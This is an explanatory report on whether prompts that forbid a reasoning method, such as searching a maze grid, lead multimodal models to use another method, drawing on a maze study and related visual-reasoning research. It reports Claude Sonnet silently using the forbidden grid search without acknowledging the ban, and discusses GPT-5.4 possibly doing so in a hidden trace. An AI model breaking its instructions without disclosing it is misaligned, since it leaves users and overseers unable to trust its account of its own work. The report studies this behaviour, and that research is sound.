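# Can a prompt that forbids a reasoning strategy make a model use another one?

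## What is a reasoning strategy, and why forbid one?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate work before it answers. When solving a logic puzzle, for example, it tries an approach, checks the result and perhaps switches to another approach. Researchers often want to know how a model reached an answer, but they can't tell this from a right answer alone. So some of them forbid the model's usual method in the prompt, the text a user sends to the model, and look at what it does instead.

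A model's working is its reasoning trace. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, define the trace as every token between the special markers that open and close the working, and the main response as whatever follows. That definition suits models whose full output anyone can read, but the large commercial providers show less. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens and reports how many each request used, which can be anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands, but it releases at most a summary of what they contain. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, the company also offers only a summary, written by a different model, and its newer models omit even that unless the developer asks for it. The guide's sample summary describes finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by dividing the larger number by the smaller, then dividing again by each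 remainder, which gives 21. A reader can see from the summary that the method was Euclid's algorithm, but couldn't tell from the answer alone, since factorising both numbers would also give 21.

Providers also let users set how much a model reasons. OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though not every model accepts every value (GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none"). Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the equivalent setting as "soft guidance" on how often and how deeply the model reasons. A low value may leave too little room for a long method, but neither setting selects a method, so a user who wants a particular one has to ask for it in words.

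### Answer, style and strategy

Asking in words is less simple than it sounds, because an instruction can bear on the answer, on the style of the written work, or on the strategy, and people who write prompts do not always keep these apart. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBench*, supply a notation that helps. They write a model's run on a problem as

x → z₁ → z₂ → … → z_T → y

where x is the problem, y is the answer, and each z is an intermediate state, such as a partial result or a list of cases still to try. A reasoning strategy, on their definition, specifies how the model generates this chain and what constraints the chain has to meet. An instruction about the answer restricts y, for example by asking for a whole number. An instruction about style restricts how the z's look on the page. An instruction about strategy restricts which z's there are and how one leads to the next.

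Under this division, all six kinds of instruction that Kwon and colleagues use are about style. They tell the model to reason in a given language, under a word limit, in capitals, without commas, in a structured data format, or with a set phrase at the end. In the example that opens their paper, a user tells the model DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words and asks for 10 + 5. The trace exceeds the limit, and the answer, 15, is correct. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers both style and strategy. Its "reasoning-process instructions" include requests to reason in a particular language, which is style, and requests to follow a set sequence of steps or avoid certain shortcuts, which are strategy.

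The line between strategy and style is not perfectly sharp. A limit of five words is nominally about style, but a model that kept to it could not write out any long method. The terms are also used loosely. Guo and colleagues call the five methods they compare "styles", but one of them, Tree-of-Thought, has the model explore several branches and take a vote, which changes what the model tries. Another, Chain-of-Draft, has the model reason step by step as usual but write the steps more tersely, which is style in the everyday sense.

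Psychologists used the concept of a strategy long before language models existed. *Age-Related Differences of Individuals' Arithmetic Strategy Utilization* quotes a definition from that literature of a strategy as "a procedure or a set of procedures" for reaching some higher goal. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* gives the example of 5 + 7, which a person can solve by recalling 12 from memory, adding 5 and 5 and then 2, or counting on seven from 5. Each method reaches the same sum through different mental work. *Switching between different cognitive strategies induces switch costs* uses vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level) and the steps by which it solves it (the algorithmic level). In these terms, a change of strategy is a change at the algorithmic level.

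### One maze, three strategies

A small maze illustrates the difference. S is the start, G is the goal, and # is a wall. The other letters label open cells. Each move goes one cell up, down, left or right.

```
S A B #
C # D E
F # # H
J K # G
```

Breadth-first search visits every cell one move from the start, then every cell two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. For each new cell, it records which cell it came from.

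| Moves from S | Cells visited at this step | Reached from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | (start) |
| 1 | A, C | S, S |
| 2 | B, F | A, C |
| 3 | D, J | B, F |
| 4 | E, K | D, J |
| 5 | H | E (K is a dead end) |
| 6 | G | H |

Reading the last column backwards from G gives H, E, D, B, A, S. Reversing that order gives the route from S to G, which is right, right, down, right, down, down. The search visited all eleven open cells to find it.

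Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another. Suppose the rule is to go down where possible and otherwise right. From S the search goes to C, F, J and K, where it gets stuck. It backs up through J, F and C to S, takes the other branch, and passes through A, B, D, E and H to G. Depth-first search is the clearest case of serial search, which means trying routes or cases one after another, backing up at dead ends, until one works. Breadth-first search also works through the cells one at a time when a model writes it out as text, so a tester who wants to know whether a model can manage without searching has to rule out both.

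Most people would do neither. They would look at the drawing, see that the passage down the left side stops at the bottom, and follow by eye the passage that leads over the top and down the right. They would not list the cells, and they could not easily say in what order they had considered them.

All three strategies end in right, right, down, right, down, down. A marker who sees only that line would mark all three correct and couldn't tell which strategy produced it. More mazes of this kind wouldn't help. Mazes with loops would help a little, because breadth-first search always finds a shortest route and depth-first search may return a longer one. A marker who insists on the shortest route would therefore catch some depth-first searches, but couldn't distinguish a shortest route found by eye from one found by breadth-first search. Even a record of the cells visited can mislead. If the depth-first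 rule had been to try right before down, the search would have gone S, A, B, D, E, H, G without meeting a dead end, and the written record would match that of a person describing the route they saw.

### Banning a method and naming one

A model's default strategy is the one it uses when the prompt doesn't mention a method. To move a model off its default, a tester can write a prohibition prompt, which forbids a named strategy ("do not search the maze step by step"), or a prescription prompt, which names the strategy to use ("look at the picture and follow the open path"). Many real prompts do both. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) is about prescription, including whether a model will follow a strategy that the prompt spells out.

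A tester can show that a model broke a prohibition by finding a single stretch of banned search in the trace, but needs positive signs of the prescribed strategy to show that the model followed a prescription. A prohibition also has loopholes. If the prompt bans only breadth-first search, a model can comply by switching to depth-first search, and the tester learns nothing about whether it can solve a maze by sight.

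Providers don't suggest either kind of prompt for everyday use of these models. OpenAI advises users to state the goal and the constraints clearly "without prescribing every intermediate step". Testers go against that advice for two reasons.

One reason to forbid a model's default strategy is to find out whether it is a habit or the only strategy the model has. Observing the default isn't enough to tell, because a model that knows five ways to solve a maze may search every time, just like a model that can only search. It is also hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they could use a strategy that they don't use. Foerst, Klug and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge vs. Action*, asked students in Vienna which study strategies would help in a given situation and whether they used them. Many recognised a helpful strategy that they did not use. Psychologists call it a production deficiency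 when someone has the abilities a strategy requires but does not use it unprompted. Some students said they had no time or found the strategy too much work, so they may have been able to use it. Others said they could not use it effectively.

The other reason to forbid a strategy is to check whether the original prompt caused the model to use it by default. Suppose a tester shows a model a picture of a maze and asks for the size of the grid and the exact list of moves. Because the request mentions a grid and moves, it may push the model towards copying the picture into rows and columns and searching there. The finding that the model "solves mazes by search" would then be a prompt artifact, a result that comes from the wording or format of the prompt but that the tester mistakes for a fact about the model's ability. This worry led Rodríguez Salgado (2026) to try forbidding search in *From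 Pixels to BFS*, the maze study that raised this report's question. If a model keeps searching despite the ban, the wording of the first prompt becomes a less likely explanation.

### Four things a model can do with a ban

A tester has to judge compliance, meaning whether the model's work obeys the instruction about strategy, separately from whether the answer is right. There are four outcomes to distinguish: the model complies and succeeds, complies and fails, violates the ban openly, or violates it silently. When a model has broken the ban, the correctness of its answer matters less, because a right answer then reflects the forbidden strategy and is not evidence about any other.

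If a model obeys the ban and still succeeds, it had another strategy available, and its default was either a habit or a product of the original prompt. To tell which, the tester would have to reword the original prompt without adding a ban. The model also has to succeed on many problems whose answers are hard to guess. The maze above would be a poor choice because its only fork is at S, so guessing between A and C is right half the time.

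A model that obeys the ban and fails may have no other strategy that works, at least on problems of that difficulty. It may also have misread the picture, in which case any method would have failed, or the ban may have been so vague that the model also gave up useful steps the tester didn't mean to exclude. The tester therefore needs the same model's results on the same problems without the ban, and preferably its results on some easier problems, where a weak alternative strategy might succeed.

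In an open violation, the model writes that it cannot solve the problem under the restriction, and then searches anyway. It may also stop there and give no answer. Stopping doesn't strictly break the ban, but it belongs with the open cases because it also shows the tester that the model took the instruction into account and reported a conflict. Such a report is a reason to suspect that no other strategy is available, but not proof, since a model can be wrong about what it can do. Automatic scoring easily misses this outcome. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) looks at failures to write text without a certain letter, and separates genuine violations from refusals in which the model explains that the task is infeasible and uses the forbidden letter in the explanation. Automatic scoring counts both as failures, so someone has to read the outputs to tell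 them apart.

A silent violation, in which the model uses the forbidden strategy without saying so, is the hardest of the four to interpret. The model may have no other strategy, or it may have one but fall back on the default because of its training. It may also be much less able to apply instructions to its working than to its final reply, in which case the violation is little evidence about its strategies. The tester can recognise the violation only by seeing the working. If the provider hides the trace, a model that found the right route by searching looks the same as one that obeyed the ban and found it by sight.

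## What happens when a model is told to solve a maze by sight?

Rodríguez Salgado's maze study gives multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, a picture of a maze and asks for a route. Most of the study measures how often the models succeed and describes their methods. A smaller experiment, on 20 mazes, forbids the models to search and tells them to solve the mazes by sight instead. Its results can only be understood by comparison with the main study, which shows what the models do without this restriction.

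### The mazes and the marking

The test set, MazeBench, has 110 computer-generated mazes on grids from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 cells. In *MazeBench*, the notes that accompany the images, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) lists eight kinds of layout, including long winding corridors, narrow chokepoints, and goals that lie close to the start but need a detour. One hundred of the mazes form a core set, divided into groups that mostly vary one feature at a time. One group varies the grid size with walls fixed at a quarter of the cells, and another varies the share of walls from none to 45% on a 9 × 9 grid. Others add traps (tiles that the route must avoid), a wall around the edge, or a different colour scheme. One group has 14 mazes with no route, and the right answer is to say that none exists. The other ten mazes are an "ultra-hard" set on 20 × 20 grids, with shortest routes of 28 to 42 moves.

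A route counts as correct only if it matches, move for move, one of the shortest routes stored with the maze. A route that reaches the goal in two more moves than necessary fails, and so does a shortest route missing from the stored list. A complete list can be long. For example, an empty 9 × 9 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners has 12,870 shortest routes.

Other tests have avoided the problem. The mazes in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) contain no loops, so only one path joins any two cells. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to replay the model's moves and check whether they reach the goal. The strict rule makes little difference to a model that searches systematically for the shortest route, but it could lower the score of a model that follows a path by eye, because it is easier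 to see that a path reaches the goal than to see that no other path is shorter.

### Scores and token counts

OpenAI's models did best. GPT-5.5, which Rodríguez Salgado added in a later version of the study, solved 96 of the 100 core mazes, and GPT-5.4 solved 91. Without added reasoning, scores ranged from 2 to 15. The table gives results and token counts for some of the models. Tokens per maze attempted are the total tokens divided by 100.

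| Model and reasoning effort | Solved (of 100) | Tokens per maze attempted | Tokens per maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 91 | about 2,650 | 2,913 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 85 | about 1,450 | 1,710 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 | about 7,300 | 9,250 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | about 8,000 | 15,171 |
| GPT-5.4, none | 12 | about 90 | 782 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, none | 4 | about 900 | 22,818 |

Opus 4.6 wrote less per maze than GPT-5.4 did at low effort, but Rodríguez Salgado calls the Claude models the least efficient, based on the last column. Opus 4.6's figure there is high because it solved only four mazes, so the tokens it used on 96 failures are divided among four successes.

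Answering "there is no route" every time would get at least 14 of the core mazes right. Without reasoning, most models scored lower than that because they tended to claim routes that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 claimed to have found a route in 25 of 28 mazes that had none. It solved all eight mazes that were empty or nearly empty, but only one of the 15 in which walls filled a quarter of the cells. It could evidently read the pictures well enough to find a straight path, but with about 90 tokens per maze, it had room for little more than the answer.

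On the ultra-hard mazes, GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved three out of ten. It found routes of 30 and 32 moves and correctly reported that one maze had no route. It wrongly called four mazes impossible, and on five of the ten it reached the limit of 8,192 output tokens. Rodríguez Salgado takes this as evidence of a step-by-step search that ran out of tokens. The results fit that explanation only loosely. Three of the four mazes wrongly called impossible had routes of 37 moves or more, but the fourth had the shortest route in the set, at 28 moves.

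### Copying the picture, then searching the copy

The best evidence about which method a model used comes from Anthropic's Claude models. They did no separate reasoning in the runs on pictures, so any working they did was visible in their replies.

Rodríguez Salgado describes how the model first copies the picture into text, row by row, and then looks for a route through the copy. On one 8 × 8 maze, Opus 4.6 lists the walls and open cells in each row. It then tries going right, hits a wall, backtracks, and tries other routes. It counts the moves in each and chooses a route of 11 moves over one of 15. This serial search is closer to depth-first search than to the breadth-first search (BFS) in the study's title.

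The copy was also wrong. Opus listed ten rows for a maze that has eight, and described an empty 5 × 5 grid as 7 × 7 and a 9 × 9 maze as 11 × 11. Each count was too high by exactly two, so the model may have counted a frame around the maze as extra cells. It also put walls in the wrong places. The 9 × 9 maze has no route, but Opus reported a 14-move route that runs through walls.

Rodríguez Salgado concludes that every model in the study works in these two stages, and that the stronger ones do better mainly because they copy the picture correctly. For GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models the evidence is indirect, because their makers hide the models' reasoning. These models get the grid size right, and GPT-5.4 solves more mazes when it can use more tokens. But the standard prompt asks for the grid size, so a correct size does not show that the model copied out the cells. A model that uses more tokens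 may be searching for longer, or it may be checking its reading of the picture.

A separate study makes at least the first stage more plausible for other companies' models. In *The Cartesian Shortcut*, Hu, Yue and colleagues (2026) counted how often models used coordinates, such as "row 2", in their intermediate reasoning while solving visual puzzles. On square grids, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 did so in 80% to 88% of cases. The puzzles covered 53 kinds of task, from sudoku to word searches, so the habit is not limited to mazes or to Claude. However, using a coordinate is a weaker sign than copying out a whole grid, and some of the puzzles ask for a coordinate as the answer.

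### The ban

The standard prompt asks for the size of the grid and an exact list of moves, so the wording of the prompt might cause the two stages. To check, Rodríguez Salgado wrote a second, "visual-intuition" prompt. It forbids the model from converting the maze into "a text grid, matrix, or row/column representation" and from using "step-by-step BFS, DFS, or any graph-search algorithm in text" (DFS is depth-first search). It tells the model to solve the maze "the way a human would", by looking at the image and tracing the open path.

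The standard prompt already banned outside tools, code and graph-search programs. Rodríguez Salgado finds it telling that models given this prompt imitated a graph-search program in words. But writing out a search in prose doesn't break that rule, because it doesn't use a program. Only the visual prompt forbids written search.

Rodríguez Salgado reports that GPT-5.4 at low effort solved 17 of 20 mazes with the visual prompt, compared with 19 of 20 with the standard prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose working was visible, broke the ban when given the visual prompt. Its reply begins with a plan to map out the walls and open paths, then goes through the maze as "Row 0", "Row 1" and so on. The copy is poor, with column 8 of the first row marked as both open and wall. According to Rodríguez Salgado, Sonnet then enumerates paths through this copy, and the violation is silent because the reply contains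 no acknowledgment that the prompt forbids this method and no statement that Sonnet cannot solve the maze another way.

Rodríguez Salgado draws two conclusions, though the evidence for both is weaker than it first appears. The first is that the standard prompt does not cause the search, since asking for a different approach did not produce a better method. The second is that a model that cannot follow a constraint will use the forbidden strategy rather than report failure.

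### What GPT-5.4's score can show

GPT-5.4 solved two fewer mazes with the visual prompt than with the standard one, a result Rodríguez Salgado describes as slightly worse. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 60% of the time (p ≈ 0.6 by Fisher's exact test). That test treats the two runs as separate samples. If both runs used the same 20 mazes, a paired test would be more suitable, but its p-value would still be between 0.5 and 0.63, depending on which mazes the model failed. The model solved 19 mazes with the standard prompt, so its score with the visual prompt would have had to fall to 13 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

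The score of 19 also seems to be the unusual one. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 at low effort solved 85 of the 100 core mazes, or 17 in every 20, which matches its score with the visual prompt. The 19 may be partly due to luck or to an easy selection of mazes. The experiment used too few mazes to show whether the visual prompt made GPT-5.4 worse.

Nobody outside OpenAI could see what GPT-5.4 did, and a bigger sample would not change that. The model solved 17 of 20 mazes. If it had obeyed the ban and had no other strategy that worked, it would have solved few, perhaps no more than the 12 in 100 it manages without reasoning. The score still leaves open the question the experiment was supposed to settle, because the model either obeyed and has a visual strategy about as good as its search, or kept searching in the hidden trace.

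GPT-5.4's low score without reasoning makes disobedience the more likely of the two explanations. A person who can see the way through a small maze needs very little working, and presumably so would a model that could see it. This isn't certain, because a model might need many steps to follow a path across a picture even if it never wrote down a grid. Rodríguez Salgado could have strengthened the case by comparing GPT-5.4's token counts under the two prompts. An unchanged count would have suggested, though not proved, that the model was doing the same thing under both.

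### What Sonnet's reply can show

Sonnet's reply is better evidence, because it shows the model doing what the prompt forbids. But it is quoted output from one model, so it can't show how often Sonnet broke the ban or whether another company's model would have done the same. The quoted lines cover only the copying, so readers have to rely on Rodríguez Salgado's description of the search that followed.

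It is also odd that Sonnet went back to copying and searching, since the method hardly works for it. With the standard prompt, Sonnet solved 6 of the 100 core mazes from pictures. Perhaps it had no better method, or perhaps it starts this way on any picture that looks like a grid, whether or not it could do something else. Rodríguez Salgado assumes the first explanation in describing a model that "lacks the capability", but the reply fits both.

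### What the prompt asked for

The visual prompt combines two bans with a positive request, and a model can follow some of these and not others. A model might break the first ban by copying out the grid, but then pick a route at a glance, which keeps the second ban and arguably meets the request. Another might never write down a grid but still break the second ban by trying one corridor after another in words ("the left passage is blocked, so go back and take the upper one"). If the prompt changes a model's score, a tester would have to try the three parts separately to find out which was responsible.

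The answer format adds another difficulty. Under the exact-path rule, a model can score only by giving an exact list of moves. Someone looking at a maze might see that the path runs along the top and then down the right-hand side, but to write that as "right, right, right, down, down" they have to count cells, which comes close to the row-and-column representation that the prompt forbids. Rodríguez Salgado describes the visual prompt as a modification of the standard one, so it may also have kept the request for the size of the grid. If it did, the model had to give the number of rows and columns while being forbidden to describe the maze in rows and columns. Sonnet's "Row 0" and "Row 1" might then be partly an attempt to supply what the format required.

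Counting cells in a picture is a separate skill that also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues asked models for the row and column of a marked cell in a picture of a maze. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model from Alibaba, got 27.1% right, and 77.9% when they added coordinate labels along the edge of the picture. A model with this weakness could follow a path correctly by eye and still fail the maze by writing "right" three times instead of four. So a wrong answer under the visual prompt does not show that the model failed to see the route.

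### Taking the grid away

Another way to move a model off its default strategy is to change the picture so that the strategy no longer fits. Hu and colleagues redrew square puzzles on circular grids, so that rows became rings and columns became wedges. The rules and correct answers stayed the same for most of the puzzles. The leading models' accuracy fell from 69–83% to 31–39%, while people's fell only from 94.5% to 88.8%.

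Even on the circular versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 tried to use square-grid coordinates in their reasoning in more than half of cases. No prompt had told them not to, but this makes Sonnet's behaviour look less like an isolated lapse. The researchers also tried a hint that told the model to convert the circular layout into a square grid before solving the puzzle. On the six tasks where they tested it, the hint changed accuracy by less than four points.

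Unlike a ban, redrawing the puzzles doesn't rely on the model to obey. But a circular grid may simply be unfamiliar and harder to read. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe each puzzle before solving it, it gave the right grid dimensions for 80.2% of square layouts and 20.8% of circular ones. Mazes were also one of two exceptions to the general pattern. Most models scored below 40% on both square and circular mazes, so redrawing them had little effect on scores. The large drop on other puzzles therefore can't be applied directly to MazeBench.

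### Handing the model the grid

Sonnet's low score on pictures could mean that it misreads them or that it searches badly. Rodríguez Salgado tried to separate the two by giving it each maze as correct text, with letters and symbols for the start, goal, walls, open cells and traps. Sonnet's score rose from 6 to 80. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 31 to 90. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that Claude searches about as well as the best models, and that its weak point is turning the picture into a grid.

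For Sonnet, the comparison changed both the input and the reasoning effort. Sonnet worked on the pictures without added reasoning and on the text at low effort, where it wrote about three times as much per maze. Effort alone can change scores greatly. GPT-5.4 went from 12 to 85 on the same pictures when Rodríguez Salgado raised its setting from "none" to "low". So an unknown part of Sonnet's gain came from the extra reasoning. The result for Opus 4.7 looks more secure. Its score of 31 on pictures is about twice the best that any model reached without added reasoning, which suggests that it had some added reasoning on the pictures too.

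Claude clearly misread the pictures. Opus 4.6 solved only two of the eight empty or nearly empty mazes, which require hardly any search, and Sonnet described the empty 5 × 5 grid as 6 × 6. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between 6 and 80 comes from misreading.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled version. They gave seven models the same mazes as pictures and as text, with prompts that differed only in the sentence describing the input. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 13.8% of the mazes from pictures and 48.9% from text when it had to give the whole route in one reply. They then retrained only the part of the model that processes images, using exercises in reading the boards of a different puzzle game, Sokoban. The model's score on pictures of mazes rose to 67.1%. This is stronger evidence than the difference between pictures and text, because the score rose when the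 researchers directly changed the suspected weakness.

The 67.1% is well above the 48.9% that the untrained model achieved with text. Text grids have difficulties of their own, so a correct one isn't necessarily the best a model can get from a picture. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 what a single move would do, it was also right more often with pictures of mazes (98.0%) than with text (87.0%). So the gap between a model's text and picture scores doesn't simply measure how badly it sees.

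None of these comparisons tests whether a model can solve a maze by sight, because a model given the maze as text has no picture to look at. They do suggest that a ban on grid search could make Sonnet worse at mazes. If Sonnet can solve them only by searching a grid, obeying the ban would take away a method it uses well once the grid is right and leave it with its weakest skill, reading the picture.

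### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the visual-intuition experiment on models released since April 2026. The closest newer test, by Zhang and colleagues in November 2026, didn't forbid any strategy. In that test, GPT-6.1 solved 89.3% of the mazes from pictures and 82.2% from text, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 97.8% from pictures and 98.7% from text. These figures are not comparable with MazeBench scores, because the mazes and the marking were more forgiving. Random moves solved 7.4% of the mazes.

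They do show that these two models lack the large gap between pictures and text that Rodríguez Salgado found in Claude. GPT-6.1 even did better with pictures. That is slight evidence against the idea that a model merely copies the picture into a grid and searches the copy, since a ready-made grid should then help at least as much as a picture. But GPT-6.1 may write its copy in a form that is easier for it to search than the researchers' version, for example with a coordinate beside every cell. It may also use the picture somewhat while looking for the route. Giving GPT-6.1 the visual prompt would not by itself show which explanation is right, because OpenAI hides this model's working too, and a high score could again come from obeying the prompt or from searching a grid anyway.

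## Do models have a visual strategy to switch to?

A model that keeps searching a grid after a prompt forbids it may have another method that would work, but that the prompt didn't get it to use. Or it may have no other method that works, in which case no wording will help. Claude Sonnet's reply in the maze experiment fits either explanation, even though Sonnet did far better with text grids than with pictures.

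Researchers can drop the ban and test for a visual strategy by setting puzzles that are hard to solve in words, giving the model the pictures or tools it would need, or training it to work differently. The studies that do this use other puzzles, and mostly models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, so they are only indirect evidence about the maze result.

### What working visually could mean

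A multimodal model converts a picture into a long series of vectors (lists of numbers) and computes with them in every layer. Some of that computation might amount to following a path by eye, without writing out the steps. A tester can ask for this in a prompt but can't directly control it, and sees only the answer.

To give models a dedicated place for visual reasoning, some developers train them to produce a few extra vectors in the middle of their reasoning, which they never turn into words. These "latent visual tokens" are supposed to represent an intermediate picture, such as a close-up of the relevant part of the image. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four of these models by replacing the tokens with zeros, random noise or tokens from an unrelated picture, or by leaving them out. For every model, at least one of these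 changes left accuracy within two percentage points of the original. On one test, a model named LanteRn scored 83% with its own tokens, 82% with each of the uninformative replacements, and 83% with tokens made from the correct close-up. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports that in several settings, models kept 78% to 100% of the benefit of latent tokens when only the markers around them remained. So a model can improve after training in "visual" reasoning without using the supposed pictures.

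Viveiros and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. A close-up contains nothing that isn't in the original image, so the model can learn to answer without using it. When they blanked out the relevant part of the image during training, LanteRn did come to rely on the tokens, scoring 75% with correct ones and about 60% with useless ones. They also trained it on a puzzle about rotating shapes, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 86% when they supplied correct tokens but only 33% with tokens it produced itself, so it had learned to use correct tokens but not to produce them. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar weakness in three models, whose latent tokens became increasingly similar as reasoning went on.

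A model could also draw. Some models produce images as well as text, and a prompt can ask them for a sketch at each step. A model that produces only text can come close by writing SVG, a code that describes a picture as a set of shapes, as in *MentalThink* (2026). Whether this counts as visual work is debatable, because a list of shapes and coordinates is also a text description.

Finally, a model can use image tools. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, both since retired from ChatGPT, which could crop, zoom in on and rotate a user's picture while they reasoned. The tools helped most clearly with finding small details (OpenAI reported 95.7% on a test of this), but a model can't find the route through a maze just by zooming in.

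A prompt alone can therefore get a model to draw only if the model is able to, and to use tools only if a developer has connected them. It can't get a model to produce latent tokens if the model never learned to. If Rodríguez Salgado's visual-intuition prompt kept the standard prompt's ban on outside tools, the models could use only whatever visual abilities they had internally.

### Puzzles that are awkward to put into words

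If a model has a visual strategy, it should show up on puzzles where writing everything down is a poor option. Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, built five kinds of puzzle with this in mind. The model has to pick the pieces that fill a silhouette, fold a chain of hinged shapes, work out where the holes end up in a folded and punched sheet of paper, restore a scrambled picture by sliding its tiles, or play Rush Hour, where cars must move aside to let a red car out of a car park. The cars stand at odd angles and positions, so a model can't simply copy them into rows and columns. Each kind of puzzle has five difficulty levels, requiring one to five steps, with 30 puzzles per level.

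Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, but at the hardest level every model scored at or below chance. The researchers then compared ways of solving Rush Hour puzzles. Versions of Gemini that drew pictures between steps generally did worse than versions that used only text. Video models, which try to solve the puzzle by animating it, never beat chance. The researchers also trained models by two published methods, each with and without latent tokens. Of all 150 puzzles, models trained by the first method solved 85 with latent tokens and 88 with text alone. Those trained by the second solved 50 with latent tokens and 63 with text alone.

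When Zeller and colleagues described the car park in text, with exact coordinates and angles for every car, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 solved the puzzles about as well as five PhD students, including two of the study's authors, did from the picture. Planning was therefore not the obstacle, and bad drawing was only part of it. When the researchers gave the drawing models correct pictures of every intermediate step, the models did much better with the silhouettes, but they only matched their text-only counterparts in the two folding tasks and did not reliably beat chance in the remaining tasks.

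GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which produce only text, gained more from the same correct pictures. These models can evidently reason from a good picture of the next step but can't make one, so, like LanteRn, they have half of a visual strategy.

Zeller and colleagues also came close to testing whether models can use a visual strategy but don't. They had a program write and refine 57 versions of the Rush Hour prompt, and none improved on the original. If the models had the ability and needed only the right wording to use it, one of the 57 might have worked. However, the program searched for prompts that raised the score, whether or not they changed the method, and the model ran at low reasoning effort throughout.

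Misreading the pictures could also explain much of this. Apart from Gemini 3 Pro, the models did not reliably beat chance even on most of the easiest puzzles, which need only one step.

### Handing over the hard part

In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a program that made the pictures for it. Each puzzle shows a small stack of cubes and three others, and the model must pick the one that is not a rotation of the first. GPT-5.2 could send commands such as "left:30" to the program, which held a 3D model of each stack and returned a picture of the result. The model could therefore keep turning a stack until it matched, without having to imagine the rotation.

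Without the program, GPT-5.2 got 50% of the puzzles right. With it, the model scored between 50% and 62.5% over ten runs, while people score about 79%. Each run had only 40 puzzles, so the best run beat the baseline by five puzzles. When the researchers let the model reset the stacks to a standard position, in which matching stacks look identical, it scored between 85% and 97.5%. It could therefore compare two pictures once they were aligned, but it could not align them without the reset.

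The researchers tried prompts that told the model to look for a direct visual match and to put that ahead of reasoning about structure. It went back to describing the stacks in words, for example as a 2 × 2 plate with an extra cube under one corner. This alone could mean that the model had a visual strategy but didn't use it. But Hayashi and Hirata then showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of one object, the second turned by 15 degrees, and asked which way it had turned. This test didn't push the model towards a different method, and the model got only one of six directions right. When the object had turned down, the model answered "up" because the top was visible. Six trials are very few, but the model also did poorly in a larger test, where it had to turn one stack until it matched another and succeeded in 14 of 80 cases.

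VGGT, a vision model trained to work out camera positions, found the right rotation in 41 of the 80. It is a transformer, the same general type of network as a language model, so Hayashi and Hirata blame GPT-5.2's failure on its training, not its architecture.

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested simpler aids on a wider range of problems. They collected 1,200 questions about diagrams, 3D scenes and real-world images, and removed those that a model could answer from a caption. In one condition, models reasoned in words about the original image. In the others, they had to plan edits to it, such as drawing a line or highlighting an object. Depending on the condition, the researchers left the edits undone, had a separate program draw them, or returned a deliberately misleading picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

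| Model | Words only | Edits planned, not drawn | Edits drawn | Misleading picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

o3 was the only model that did best with drawn edits, and its margin was 0.3 points. On geometry problems, GPT-5.5 fell from 81% with words to 60% when it only planned edits, and to 46% when it saw them drawn. The drawings were often wrong, which makes the comparison unfair to visual reasoning. An automatic judge scored the models' choice of edit at least 0.96 out of 1 on average, but scored the accuracy of the drawings only about 0.6.

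The misleading pictures lowered every model's score further, so the models were not ignoring them. Yan and colleagues use this result to distinguish whether a picture helps a model from whether the model's answer depends on it. GPT-5.5's answers depended on pictures that made it perform worse. This counts against the idea that the model was simply unwilling to switch strategies, because it did change how it worked when told to, but did no better as a result.

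### Imagery without images

One result seems to contradict all this. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models a task that psychologists designed in 1989 to study mental images. In a typical item, the subject imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left, attaches a J to the bottom, and names the resulting object, an umbrella. The researchers used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones. One hundred people heard the instructions and were not allowed to draw, while the models received the instructions as text. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it described the finished figure.

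People averaged 2.85, GPT-5 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. The model o3 averaged 3.13, and McCarty and Morales count it among those that beat people. But its p-value of 0.0067 is above the 0.0028 threshold they set to correct for multiple comparisons. The p-values for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are well below that threshold.

How to interpret this depends on whether the task requires a mental picture. Many psychologists have held that a person can't solve it without one, because the umbrella doesn't appear until the parts come together. If they are right, a model that succeeds must have something picture-like inside it. McCarty and Morales instead favour the view that propositional reasoning, meaning reasoning with statements such as "the curved side now faces up", may be enough, because the models received no picture and worked on text.

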